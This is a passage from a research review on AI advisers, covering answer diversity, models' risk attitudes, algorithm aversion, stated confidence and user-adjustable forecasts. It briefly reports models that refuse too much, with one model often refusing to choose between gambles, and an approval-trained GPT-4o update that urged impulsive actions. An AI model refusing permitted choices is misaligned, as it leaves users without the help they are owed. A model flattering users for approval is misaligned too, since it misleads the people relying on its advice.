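Preference training also isn't the only possible cause of repetitive answers. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which imitating example answers preserved diversity and preference training reduced it. But *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that some families of models lose the most diversity while imitating examples, and that some models are too diverse. Hamilton and Mimno traced an open model's habit of writing about lighthouses and a character called Elias to 3,053 stories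 in the data it was trained on after learning to predict text. The model was copying those examples, so raters' taste need not have played any part.

Trained models can also still produce many of the answers they seldom give. Zhang and colleagues asked models for several answers with a probability for each, instead of a single answer. In creative writing, this increased diversity to 1.6 to 2.1 times its usual level. An adviser that always gives the conventional recommendation may therefore still be able to give an unusual one.

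### Similar answers from different models

If training favours typical answers, different models might converge on the same ones. An overseer who asked three of them for advice would then get much less than three independent opinions. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each of many models to 100 open-ended requests. They scored how similar pairs of answers were in meaning, with 1 as a perfect match. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

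Jiang and colleagues compared these figures with those for pairs of answers to unrelated requests, which is a weak comparison because such answers are bound to be very different. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, instead used answers to the same request that expressed different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of those pairs also scored above 0.8. Pairs from the original study scored that high two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains.

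Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 new metaphors about time from 15 models. About 80% compared time to a river, and the rest used dozens of other comparisons, including a pickpocket and a glacier. Nobody has given the same requests to a matched group of people, who might also write mostly about rivers. Jiang and colleagues did not determine why the models were so similar.

A good model should repeat itself when a question has one correct answer. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* reports that between 40% and 79% of questions in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, got answers with only one meaning after training, but most of those questions have one correct answer. Repetition is more worrying when several options are equally good. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) found that models gave the same option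 in more than 94% of calls when all the options should have been equally likely.

Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each answer and compared the average ratings with reward models' scores. The scores matched the ratings less well when people disagreed or rated the answers about equally. This suggests one way that training could narrow a model's answers. If a reward model scores one of several equally popular answers higher, training will favour that answer for no good reason. The ratings don't show that the favoured answer is usually the conventional one.

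### Whether training makes models avoid risk

Ordinary preference training has no built-in penalty for variable results. *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* (2025) points out that popular methods use only the average reward. Suppose raters always give a cautious answer 0.6, but give a bold answer 1 in 70% of cases and 0 in the rest. The bold answer averages 0.7, so training favours it. Training would favour the cautious answer only if raters punished bad results more heavily or a developer changed the objective.

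*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method by Chaudhary and colleagues that changes the objective to focus on the worst-scoring answers instead of the average. In the example above, the worst 30% of bold answers score 0, so the cautious answer scores better under this objective. But the method is meant to prevent rare harmful outputs, not to please users.

Training can make a model more cautious. In *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024) trained Mistral 7B, an open model, on examples of harmless, helpful and honest behaviour. The original model was mostly neutral towards risk. After training on all three qualities, 98% of its responses were risk-averse. It also became useless at predicting companies' investment from their earnings calls, with an average score close to zero. Models trained on only one of the qualities predicted investment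 better than the original did. However, the experiment taught the model particular values rather than rewarding it for users' approval, and the model was very small by current standards.

Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, tested much newer models. In one test, a model chose between a fixed number of tokens and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing, which is worth 10 on average. The researchers varied the fixed amount to find where the model switched between the two options. Because the amounts were whole numbers, a model that simply maximises the average switches at about 9.5, and a lower figure means more caution. Among OpenAI's full-size models, GPT-4.1 switched at 7.57, GPT-5.1 at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49. Caution decreased across these versions, which is the opposite of what we should expect if training on human approval generally made models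 timid.

Other developers' models did not all follow that pattern, and several were more careful with a person's tokens than with their own:

| Model | Choosing for itself | Choosing for a person | Choosing for another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |

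The newer Claude Opus 5.5 was even more risk-averse and often refused to choose. Mikaelson and colleagues warn that leading models may be moving toward extremes, with some refusing too much and others considering only the average.

Four leading models also became more cautious as the stakes rose. In these tests, the gamble paid either half or one and a half times its average value. Claude Sonnet 5 would accept a sure amount about 10% below that average instead of a gamble worth $10 on average, and about 24% below it, or $7.6 million, when the gamble was worth $10 million. The discount rose from about 5% to 15% for Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and from zero to 8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

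Much of this caution at high stakes could be good advice. An extra million dollars matters less to someone who already has ten million. If each doubling of wealth is equally valuable to a person with no other money, an even chance of $5 million or $15 million is worth as much as a certain $8.7 million, which is 13% below the average payout. Opus 5 and Gemini accepted a similar discount. Giving up 10% on a ten-dollar bet is harder to defend.

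Mikaelson and colleagues do not know why stakes affect these models' choices. They suggest that the models may be imitating human caution in their training data, or that later training may have made them more cautious when consequences are large. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) confirms that later training can change a model's attitude to risk, so developers could set it deliberately. None of these experiments compared models that differed only in whether they were trained on users' approval. Choices between lotteries may also be a poor predictor of the advice a model gives about a career or an illness.

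### Cautious advice that departs from the consensus

Caution and consensus differ most clearly in relationship advice. In *Recognition Without Authorization*, Van Nuenen (2026) gave four inexpensive, widely used language models 11,565 posts from a Reddit relationships forum and compared their advice with the highest-voted human comment on each post. The models identified many of the same problems as the commenters but were much less likely to tell people to leave.

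Van Nuenen scored how far the wording favoured leaving over staying. The human comments averaged 0.58, and the models averaged between 0.20 and 0.40. On 153 posts where at least 70% of comments used language about leaving, the top comments averaged 0.87 and the models 0.34 to 0.57. The gap between the models and the human comments was therefore widest where the consensus was strongest.

The gap widens partly because van Nuenen selected threads full of calls to leave, which guarantees a high human score. The models did respond to the situation, and their scores were 14 to 20 points higher on these posts than overall. The commenters may also be wrong, because they hear only one side and don't live with the results.

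The models could probably have been blunter. When van Nuenen asked them to write like a commenter on the forum, the gap in recommendations to leave shrank by 38%. Van Nuenen suggests that safety training plausibly contributes to their usual style, along with the averaging of many sources in the training data. Training on this forum's votes would have made them blunter, since its readers reward certainty and clear instructions.

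### When approval favours boldness

Other evidence suggests that people often approve of confident advice. A 2024 study by Zhou and colleagues, cited in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), found that language models were reluctant to express uncertainty. The study also examined human preference data used in training and found that raters were biased against answers that expressed uncertainty. Training on such data would make a model sound bolder, even if its recommendations stayed the same.

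In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed a donation with a chatbot or another person. The chatbots stated their opinions and justified their recommendations more often than the human advisers did, and participants rated them more trustworthy and convincing. The experiment did not vary how opinionated the advisers were, so something else may explain the ratings. Participants' donations did not differ from those of people who received no advice.

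Seeking approval can also push an adviser toward bold numerical forecasts, because people who care mostly about exact hits will dislike forecasts near the average. But blatant mistakes drive people away from any adviser, and a mistake may look more blatant when the recommendation was unusual. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether the overseer judges the advice when it arrives or after seeing the outcome.

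People also differ in how much caution they want. In *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* (2026), participants noticed that a model seemed to give safer advice when a user disclosed being autistic. Some appreciated being steered away from burnout, while others felt the advice was to hold back and blend in. A model trained on the average of their ratings could suit neither group.

None of these studies links people abandoning an adviser after errors to developers making their models more cautious. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the clearest public case of training on users' approval, produced a model that urged impulsive actions. Where models are cautious, safety training is at least as likely a cause as developers' fear of losing users, since users have little reason to like refusals.

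A developer could test whether rewarding user retention makes advice more cautious by training two copies of a model that differ only in whether the reward includes retention. Both copies would answer the same questions about risky choices, numerical forecasts and cases where good evidence contradicts majority opinion. If the copy trained on retention were more cautious, the developer would still need to check whether users had left because of runs of errors or for some other reason. It could do this by giving one group of users answers with several errors in a row, giving another group the same errors spread out, and training a separate copy on each group's retention.

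## Showing track records and stating confidence

If overseers abandon good advisers because they misread a few visible errors, developers could show them the adviser's full record or have the adviser state how likely each answer is to be right. A summary of an algorithm's accuracy often makes people more willing to use it, but in the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, watching a model forecast one case after another made people less willing.

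### Histories, averages and comparisons

You, Yang and Li (2022), in *Algorithmic versus Human Advice*, ran five experiments in which participants received identical advice from an algorithm or a person. Participants mostly followed the advice more when it came from the algorithm. Telling them about the algorithm's errors in aggregate did not reduce this preference, but presenting its performance in a more elaborate format did. The researchers suggest that the elaborate format took more mental effort, which interfered with using the advice. The preference was also weaker among people who enjoy effortful thinking less.

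A case-by-case history also takes effort to digest, but people's expectations probably matter too. In the first of the 2015 studies, people who had not seen the model forecast expected far too much of it, so a one-line summary of its accuracy would probably have disappointed them as well. Whatever its format, a record should increase use of an adviser that turns out better than people expected and reduce use of one that turns out worse.

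Watching an adviser perform doesn't always make people less willing to rely on it. Jones and colleagues cite several experiments in which people relied more on more accurate systems, whether they had read about the accuracy or observed it. Those experiments compared better systems with worse ones, while the 2015 studies compared watching a model with not watching it, so both results can be true. *Beyond Predictions* (2025) cites another experiment in which accuracy information significantly increased trust, but making the model easier to interpret had no robust effect.

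Short histories are also unreliable. Suppose an adviser is right 80% of the time and a human 65% of the time, and their errors are independent. After ten cases, the human has a 15% chance of having the better record and a 15% chance of being tied. The human's chance of being ahead is still 10% after 20 cases, but falls below 1% after 100. A summary of a long record removes most of this noise, and showing the human's accuracy beside it lets the overseer compare the two.

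Telling people how well an algorithm performs doesn't persuade all of them to use it. *Measuring Preferences for Algorithms* (Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, 2024) varied how much people earned by handing a decision to an algorithm, which measures their reluctance in money. Suppose a person earns $1 for each correct answer of their own. If they are right 65% of the time and the algorithm 80%, someone who cares only about money should use the algorithm whenever it pays more than about 81 cents per correct answer. Someone who insists on a full dollar gives up as much as 15 cents per question to keep control. The study found that performance information made people more willing to use the algorithm when ceding control cost them more than trusting their own assessment, but they still used it too little.

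Antoniou gives a simple model of why some reluctance survives. A person approves an answer from source g when

expected quality, given the evidence and g ≥ c(g),

where c(g) is the person's dislike of using that source. A track record can correct a mistaken belief about quality, but it doesn't change c(g). That dislike may partly be the general reluctance to hand over decisions described earlier, which Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025), in *Delegating in the Age of AI*, link to a wish for autonomy more than to distrust of AI. If so, better records will help most with people who underestimate the adviser and least with people who already know that it is better.

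### More use and better use

*Interaction Context is Key* (Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe, 2025) pooled 89 effect sizes from 32 experimental studies of ways to reduce algorithm aversion. The average effect was 0.23. Of the methods that concerned the human, the algorithm or the context in which the two interact, those that changed the context had the largest effect, 0.55.

These effects, like those in the earlier meta-analyses, are measured in standard deviations. If the outcome follows a bell curve, an effect of 0.23 means that a randomly chosen person who received the intervention has a 56% chance of showing less aversion than a randomly chosen person who did not, compared with 50% if there were no effect. An effect of 0.55 means a 65% chance. If the outcome were the weight of advice and its standard deviation were 0.3, the two effects would raise the weight by about 0.07 and 0.17.

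Reducing people's aversion to an adviser can still make their decisions worse. Suppose a person who is right 65% of the time follows an adviser in half of all cases, and an intervention raises this to 70% of cases, chosen without regard to the quality of the advice. If the adviser is right 80% of the time, the person's accuracy rises from 72.5% to 75.5%. If the adviser is right only 50% of the time, the same reduction in aversion lowers accuracy from 57.5% to 54.5%.

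Using the good adviser more selectively would improve accuracy more than using it more often. Suppose its 80% average comes from the same split as in the earlier example, 90% on ordinary cases and 40% on unusual ones. A person who still follows it on only half of all cases, but chooses only ordinary ones, is right 77.5% of the time.

Irlenbusch argues that use or acceptance alone doesn't show that reliance is well placed. Researchers have to count over-reliance and under-reliance separately, as *Adjust for Trust* (2025) does for cases where the user and the AI system initially disagree.

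One of the methods that Capogrosso and colleagues consider most promising is telling people how many others found the algorithm useful. That number is some evidence of quality if those users could check the results. But users also like advisers that flatter them or hide their own mistakes, so a high number could lead people to rely more on such an adviser. Capogrosso and colleagues also suggest describing the task as more objective, but this gives people no information about the adviser's accuracy.

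### Probability forecasts after a miss

An adviser that gives a 30% chance of frost is not clearly wrong if no frost comes. Joslyn and LeClerc (2012), in *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error*, studied whether such forecasts reduce the effects of forecast errors. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, describes experiments on this question in detail.

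In one of them, 304 students managed a town's roads for 120 virtual winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000. Not salting them brought a $6,000 penalty if the temperature fell to freezing and cost nothing otherwise. Salting therefore saved money in the long run whenever the chance of freezing exceeded 1,000/6,000, or about 17%.

All participants saw a temperature forecast. Some groups also saw the chance of freezing, either as a percentage or as a number of days out of 100 "like this", and another group saw a recommendation on whether to salt. The forecasts missed by an average of 3.3°F on half the nights and 6.5°F on the other half. The stated chances were well calibrated in both halves, so this is one of the few experiments that kept an adviser calibrated while its errors grew. The table covers participants who had the smaller errors first. Dollar figures are average expected losses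 per night compared with the best possible decisions.

| Shown with the temperature | Loss with smaller errors | Loss with larger errors | Average trust (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of freezing, as a percentage | $91 | $355 | 2.6 |
| Chance of freezing, as days out of 100 | $89 | $320 | 2.8 |
| Recommendation only | $127 | $459 | 2.2 |
| Nothing | $140 | $521 | 2.1 |

The larger errors worsened everyone's decisions, but significantly less for people who saw a probability. Those people also trusted the forecasts more overall, though their trust did not fall significantly less than other people's when the errors grew. The experiment therefore supports stating probabilities but does not show that they protect trust from forecast errors.

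Even the improvement in decisions may have come more from the information in the probabilities than from greater tolerance of errors. The temperature forecasts were the same in both halves, but the average chance of freezing rose from 25% to 36%, and the probabilities showed this clearly. On comparable nights, people who saw probabilities salted more often once the errors grew (72%, up from 64%), while the others salted less often (58%, down from 63%).

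People who received the best possible recommendations did no better than people who saw only a temperature. During the half with larger errors, the right decision was to salt every night, although most nights stayed above freezing. If each night has a 36% chance of freezing, five nights in a row will all stay above freezing about 11% of the time. Someone who sees only "salt the roads" will count those nights as five mistakes, even though every recommendation was correct.

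Giving forecasts as probabilities made no significant difference to decisions or trust among participants who saw the larger errors first. These participants rated the later, more accurate forecasts 2.4 for trust on average, compared with 2.9 from people who saw those forecasts first. Probabilities also did not make people fully rational. The few participants who described salting above a certain percentage chance gave an average cut-off of about 31%, well above the optimal 17%.

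### Whether people dislike uncertain advice

Many advisers avoid admitting uncertainty because they expect to lose their audience. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) found little reason for this fear in 11 studies with 4,806 participants. Participants judged advisers who said they were "not sure" less favourably, but they did not dislike advisers who gave a range, stated a probability or called one event more likely than another. When choosing between two advisers, they were more likely to pick the one who gave uncertain advice. However, Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* notes that participants disliked it when confident-seeming advisers qualified their advice with "probably".

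Those studies measured opinions of the advice and the adviser, while Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice That Is Accompanied…*, measured whether people followed the advice. Across 12 studies, 17,615 participants made predictions, mostly about the results of sports games, and then saw a forecast, usually from a statistical model. For example, half the participants might read that two American football teams would score 45 points in total, while the others also read that there was a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. In 11 of the studies, people followed the forecast at least slightly more when it came with a range, although the difference was not always statistically significant. In one of these studies, participants had to accept or reject the model for all the games at once, which resembles a decision to abandon it.

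Gaertig and Simmons suggest that a range makes the adviser more credible and shows people when their own guess is unreasonable. The increase in advice-taking didn't depend on whether the advice was good, so a range can also make people follow a poor forecast. Since participants made their choices before the games, these studies don't show how people respond when the results fall outside the range several times in a row.

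Giving a range could help after a miss because it defines what counts as a miss. A forecast of exactly 45 points will almost always be wrong, so a user who counts only exact hits will see almost nothing but errors. A calibrated 75% range is wrong only a quarter of the time, and it will miss all of any three given games 1.6% of the time. For a 90% range, the chance of three misses is one in 1,000, so three misses in a row are stronger evidence of a fault.

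Leffrang, whose dissertation includes work with Müller on displaying uncertainty in forecasts, concludes more generally that disclosing an algorithm's imperfections can reduce aversion to it. The amount disclosed may matter. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) cites a study by Xu and colleagues in which medium levels of uncertainty increased trust. But a well-calibrated adviser can't choose its stated confidence to please users. It would be miscalibrated if it said 70% because that sounds thoughtful when 95% would be accurate.

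### Learning what an AI system's confidence means

Language models can state uncertainty in words or numbers. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) cites experiments in which reliable expressions of uncertainty improved users' trust, satisfaction and accuracy. It also describes a tool that converts phrases such as "might" and "I am not entirely sure" into confidence scores, which could let a developer check whether a model's wording matches its accuracy. The 2018 results suggest that wording matters, since "I'm not sure" reduces goodwill toward an adviser and "70% likely" seems not to. Raters who mark down hedged answers during training may therefore dislike vague hedges more than uncertainty itself, but none of these studies compared the two in training data.

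Calibration only helps if people use the stated confidence well. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested whether people can learn what an AI system's confidence means, even when it is misleading. In each of 50 trials, the 200 participants watched coloured dots on a screen, then saw an AI system's answer about which colour was more common, along with its confidence. They judged whether the answer was right and were immediately told whether it was. Both colours had the same number of dots, so the confidence was the only useful clue. The researchers generated the confidence artificially, without a language model, and made the system right half the time in every group.

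| How the confidence behaved | Correct judgements, first ten trials | Correct judgements, last ten trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

Within 50 trials, people learned to correct for an AI's stated confidence when it was too high or too low. They found it much harder to learn that high confidence meant a wrong answer, and 44% of the group that had to learn this failed to do so.

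The standard group did not have a well-calibrated adviser, despite the name. The published settings imply that an answer with a stated confidence of 60% was right about 96% of the time. Participants mainly had to learn the confidence level above which to accept answers, which is easier than learning how much to rely on an answer that is right 60% of the time. Ordinary users also seldom learn immediately whether each of 50 answers was right. *Adjust for Trust* used more realistic assistants, but its calibrated one was right 71% of the time and its overconfident one 64%, so comparing them would not separate the effect of calibration from that of accuracy.

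Li and Steyvers also model how trust changes after each answer. A user translates stated confidence c into a perceived chance of being right, v:

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c)).

Here b is the user's baseline trust and w is their sensitivity to the stated confidence. After each answer, b changes by α(g − v), where α is a learning rate and g is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. A similar rule changes w. Participants initially believed that an answer with 50% confidence was right about 65% of the time. With a learning rate of 0.18, three errors in a row at that confidence would lower that estimate to 57%.

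Because the learning rate stays fixed, the same three errors reduce trust as much after 10,000 answers as after ten. If people learn this way, they will keep over-reacting to runs of errors from an adviser with a long, stable record. Showing a summary of that record on the screen might counteract this, because users would not have to remember it.

### What a notice about errors could say

Developers could tell overseers in advance what a sound adviser's mistakes look like. For the adviser that is right 80% of the time, a notice might read:

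> In the last 1,000 cases like yours, this system was right 80% of the time, and staff working alone were right 65%. The system will probably make about 40 mistakes in your next 200 cases, with a 73% chance of three in a row at some point and a 5% chance of five in a row. If you find ten or more mistakes in any of the ten blocks of 20 cases, switch to staff and report the problem.

The warning sign is a count of errors because a run of errors is a poor way to detect faults. A faulty adviser that is right 40% of the time will often break up its runs of errors with correct answers. The table compares two possible alarms, assuming that a fault begins at the start of a block.

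| Alarm | Chance of a false alarm in 200 cases | Chance of catching the broken adviser within 20 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Five errors in a row | 5% | 48% |
| Ten or more errors in a block of 20 | 3% | 87% |

Ten errors in 20 cases also fits the earlier standard for switching. If the chance of a fault was 1% before the block, that many errors lowers the adviser's expected accuracy to about 65%, the same as the human's. An overseer with a better alternative should switch after fewer errors.

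If the adviser states its confidence, the notice can be more precise. The expected number of errors is the sum of (1 − stated confidence) over the cases, so a well-calibrated adviser should average half an error in ten answers at 95% confidence and four in ten answers at 60%. It would make three or more errors in the first ten only about 1% of the time, but six or more in the second ten 17% of the time. Three errors at 95% confidence are therefore more worrying than six at 60%. A display that counts errors separately at each level of confidence would show this without the overseer having to calculate anything.

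LeClerc's second road-salting experiment, with 169 students, tested a related kind of notice. Two groups received an explanation with the daily recommendation. One explanation gave the arithmetic behind the 17% threshold, and the other was that following the advice would pay off in the long run, even if it sometimes led to unnecessary salting or a missed frost. LeClerc expected one or both to increase trust and compliance. Neither covered how many misses in a row to expect or what pattern would signal a fault, so the experiment did not test the notice proposed here.

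A notice telling people that runs of errors are normal would need to be tested with both sound and broken advisers, because it could persuade people to keep any adviser, including one that has failed. The notice succeeds only if, compared with having no notice, people keep the sound adviser more often and drop the broken one at least as quickly.

### Records that mislead

An accurate track record can still mislead people about how reliable the next answer is. Suppose an adviser was right on 800 of its first 1,000 cases, and then a software update lowered its accuracy to 60%. After 200 more cases, its overall record would show about 77%, although a human who is right 65% of the time would be the better choice. A record of only the last 200 cases would show about 60%. Shorter records reveal changes sooner but are noisier. For an adviser that is right 80% of the time, the standard error is about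 3 percentage points over 200 cases and 6 points over 50. Developers should therefore date the record, start a new one for each version of the model, and show recent results beside the long-run figure.

The track record may also come from easier cases than those the overseer handles. An adviser that is right on 90% of ordinary cases and 40% of unusual ones would be right 80% of the time overall if a fifth of the cases were unusual, but only 60% of the time in a specialist clinic where three fifths were.

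Comparing an AI adviser with humans can make the less accurate of the two look more accurate if they handle different work. In the following example, an office sends most easy cases to an AI adviser and most hard ones to its staff.

| | AI adviser | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Easy cases | 81 of 90 right (90%) | 19 of 20 right (95%) |
| Hard cases | 5 of 10 right (50%) | 48 of 80 right (60%) |
| All cases | 86% | 67% |

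The adviser leads by 19 points overall, although the staff do better on both easy and hard cases. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. The office can avoid it by comparing the adviser and the staff on the same cases, or at least by reporting easy and hard cases separately.

Developers also have an incentive to publish only flattering results. Suppose a developer tests an adviser on ten sets of 100 cases, and its true accuracy is 80% on all of them. The best of the ten results will typically be about 86% by chance. If the developer publishes only that result, the figure is true, but users will see about 20 errors in their first 100 cases when they expected 14. They may then conclude that a sound adviser has broken. A developer can prevent this by naming the test cases before running the test and publishing every result, or by having the customer or an independent body keep the record.

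## Letting users adjust the advice

A track record can change what an overseer believes about an adviser, but the overseer may still have to accept all of its advice or none. Participants in the 2015 experiments on algorithm aversion had only those two options. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), the same researchers, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, tested whether people would use an imperfect model more if they could change its forecasts slightly.

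### Small changes to a model's forecasts

In all three studies, participants predicted how real US high school students had ranked on a standardised maths test, using nine facts about each student. They learned that the model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average, and they earned more if their own average error was smaller.

In Study 1, 288 people in a university laboratory made 20 forecasts each. Only 32% of those who had to choose between the model's unchanged forecasts and their own chose the model. The share was 76% among people who could adjust each of the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% among people who could replace any 10 of the 20. A fourth group was not given a choice, and everyone in it saw the model's forecasts and could change them freely. All three groups that could make changes had significantly smaller errors than the group that could not.

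People who could adjust the model's forecasts did better because they used the model more, not because they were better forecasters. People who rejected the model never saw its forecasts, and some of them made very large errors.

Study 2 tested how much freedom to adjust a model's forecasts people need before they will choose to use it. Among its 816 online participants, the model was chosen by 47% of those who could make no changes, 71% of those who could change forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, 71% with a limit of 5 and 68% with a limit of 2. With about 200 people per group, the study could have missed a real difference of up to 12 points between the widest and narrowest limits, but even the 2-percentile limit attracted many more people than allowing no changes. Those who chose the model didn't use all their freedom either, moving its forecasts by averages of 5.0, 2.6 and 1.3 percentiles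 under the three limits. Each group that could make changes again had smaller errors than the group that could not.

People are more willing to use advice they can adjust, whether it comes from an algorithm or a person. In a supplementary experiment with 2,014 people, the option to adjust forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised the share choosing the model's forecasts from 46% to 69%, and the share choosing another participant's forecasts from 21% to 41%. This fits the evidence that people dislike handing over decisions to anyone.

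### After people have seen the model's errors

Participants in the first two studies chose a method before they had used the model. In Study 3, 818 people made ten forecasts using a method the researchers assigned. Half had to use the model's forecasts unchanged, a quarter could adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, and a quarter could adjust them freely. Everyone then learned their average error and earnings, and chose a method for ten more forecasts.

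In every group, more than 80% chose to keep using the model in some form. Between 51% and 74% chose to adjust its forecasts, and 11–19% chose to forecast alone. Of the people who could adjust the forecasts in the first round, 30% chose to use the model unchanged in the second, compared with 12% of those who had to use it unchanged in the first. But this second group had made no forecasts of their own, so they had not seen how hard the task was.

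| Method chosen for the second ten forecasts | Average error (percentiles) |
|---|---|
| The model, adjusted by up to 10 | 17.9 |
| The model, unchanged | 18.2 |
| The model, adjusted freely | 20.3 |
| Own forecasts | 24.5 |

Participants chose these methods themselves, so some of the gaps may reflect differences in skill. However, the researchers randomly assigned people to be offered either limited or free adjustment, and those offered limited adjustment made smaller errors overall.

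In an earlier version of the paper, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey also reported that adjusting the model made people more tolerant of its errors. Only the group that had used the model unchanged became significantly less satisfied and less confident after learning how large the errors were. The published version leaves this result out of the main text because participants read about two other methods before rating their satisfaction and confidence a second time, and this could have changed their answers.

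Study 3 is good evidence that people will keep using a model they know is imperfect if they can change its forecasts. It doesn't show how people respond to a run of errors, because participants received one average for ten forecasts. The model's forecasts also came without individual confidence levels, so the study didn't test whether calibration matters.

### Repeating the experiment

In *Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion*, Gubaydullina, Judek and colleagues (2021) repeated the comparison with 157 students who forecast a share price in ten rounds. The price averaged about €100. When students could not change the algorithm's forecasts, 44% chose it, and when they could adjust them by up to €5, 69% did.

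A third group could influence the algorithm's inputs. Before it made any forecasts, they chose one of four settings for how much weight it would give to investors' mood. In this group, 58% chose the algorithm, which was not significantly more than the 44%. Gubaydullina and colleagues conclude that people want the final say over the result. But the gap between 58% and 69% could also easily be chance, so the experiment doesn't show that control over outputs works better than control over inputs. The students also knew that investors' mood was the weakest of the four influences on the price, so the choice may have seemed unimportant.

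*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) reports a newer replication, in which 280 people predicted hourly bicycle rentals from the weather and the time. A quarter of those who could adjust the model's predictions by up to 50 bicycles still rejected the model, compared with about half of those who could make no changes. The table shows the share of people who chose the model in each experiment.

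| Task | No changes allowed | Limited changes allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Test scores, Study 1 | 32% | 76% |
| Test scores, Study 2 | 47% | 68–71% |
| Share prices | 44% | 69% |
| Bicycle rentals | 51% | 74% |

Bohlen and colleagues also showed some participants graphs of how each factor affected the model's predictions. Of these participants, 64% chose the model, compared with 60% of those who saw no graphs, a difference that could be due to chance. Average errors were 128 bicycles when people could not change the model's predictions, 110 with the 50-bicycle limit, and 100 when everyone saw the predictions and could change them freely. The difference between the last two was not significant. Free adjustment may have done well because nobody in that group could opt out of seeing the predictions.

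Other attempts have been less successful. Cheng and Chouldechova (2023), in another paper called *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, only partly confirmed that adjusting outputs helps, and reported problems reproducing the earlier result. Letting people choose which algorithm to train made them more willing to use it, but letting them change the inputs did not, and combining control over the training and the outputs had no added benefit. In Hussein's dissertation *A Look into How a Human-In-The-Loop Experience…* (2021), the group with more involvement both looked at the model and followed it less often than the control group did.

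Kilburn and Jackson (2025), in *Algorithm Aversion Persists*, found that experience with a decision aid lowered trust in it, and that being able to customise it had no significant effect on trust. Their conference abstract gives no sample size or estimates, so they may have missed a useful effect. Their result needn't contradict the other studies, because they measured trust rather than use. In Studies 1 and 2 by Dietvorst and colleagues, letting people make changes greatly increased their use of the model but did not notably change their confidence in it.

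People seem to use a model more when they can make small changes to its forecasts, at least when they choose between the model and their own judgement at the start of a task. The evidence that they will keep using it through repeated errors comes mainly from Study 3.

### What greater use is worth

Adjustments can make individual forecasts worse, so an organisation has to weigh that loss against the gain from more people using the model. Suppose, for illustration, that the model's average error is 22, rising to 23 once people adjust it, and that people forecasting on their own have an average error of 27. If 40% of people use the unadjusted model and the rest forecast on their own, the average error across everyone is 25.0. If 70% use the adjustable model, it is 24.2.

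If people who use the model and people who don't are equally skilled, the change pays only when the new level of use exceeds

old level of use × (own error − model's error) / (own error − adjusted model's error).

Here the break-even share of users is 40% × 5/4, or 50%. If more than 80% of people already use the unadjusted model, no increase in use can make up for the damage from adjustments.

Students forecasting share prices missed by €18.3 on average with their own forecasts. The algorithm missed by €13.4, or €13.5 after students adjusted it. Use of the algorithm had to rise from 44% to only about 45% to offset the accuracy lost to these adjustments, and it rose to 69%.

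Free adjustment is riskier. Given the errors in Study 3 and the 47% of people who chose the unadjusted model in Study 2, about 70% would have to choose a freely adjustable model before it reduced the average error. In an experiment from the earlier version of the paper by Dietvorst and colleagues, 1,040 people ranked US states by airline passengers. Letting people replace any 10 of the model's 20 forecasts raised the share choosing it from 47% to 77%, but the group's average error hardly changed. Some of those who chose the model replaced its forecasts with much worse ones. Those who rejected it also made larger errors than people who rejected the unadjustable model, perhaps because more of the careful forecasters had chosen the adjustable one.

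When the alternative is as accurate as the model, getting people to use the model more doesn't make up for accuracy lost through their adjustments. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, gave 292 people the test-score task and a choice between forecasts from the model and from another participant. The forecasts were almost identical, and participants knew that both sources were equally accurate on average. They chose the model 66% of the time when they had to accept the forecasts as they were. When they could change them freely, they chose it 7 percentage points more often, but the average error rose from 17.4 to 18.0 percentiles.

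Participants were also poor at finding the forecasts that most needed correcting. They changed 60% of the least accurate quarter of forecasts and 64% of the rest. Their changes averaged 9.6 percentiles for the worst forecasts and 11.3 for the others. This kind of review would give little protection to an organisation that relies on a person to catch serious mistakes.

### When users know something the model doesn't

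The participants in Sele and Chugunova's experiment saw the same facts about each student that the model used, and nobody told them how accurate their earlier changes had been, so they had little basis for telling a good forecast from a bad one. A hotel manager who knows that a concert has just been cancelled has a better reason to change a forecast, because the forecast may still include the concertgoers.

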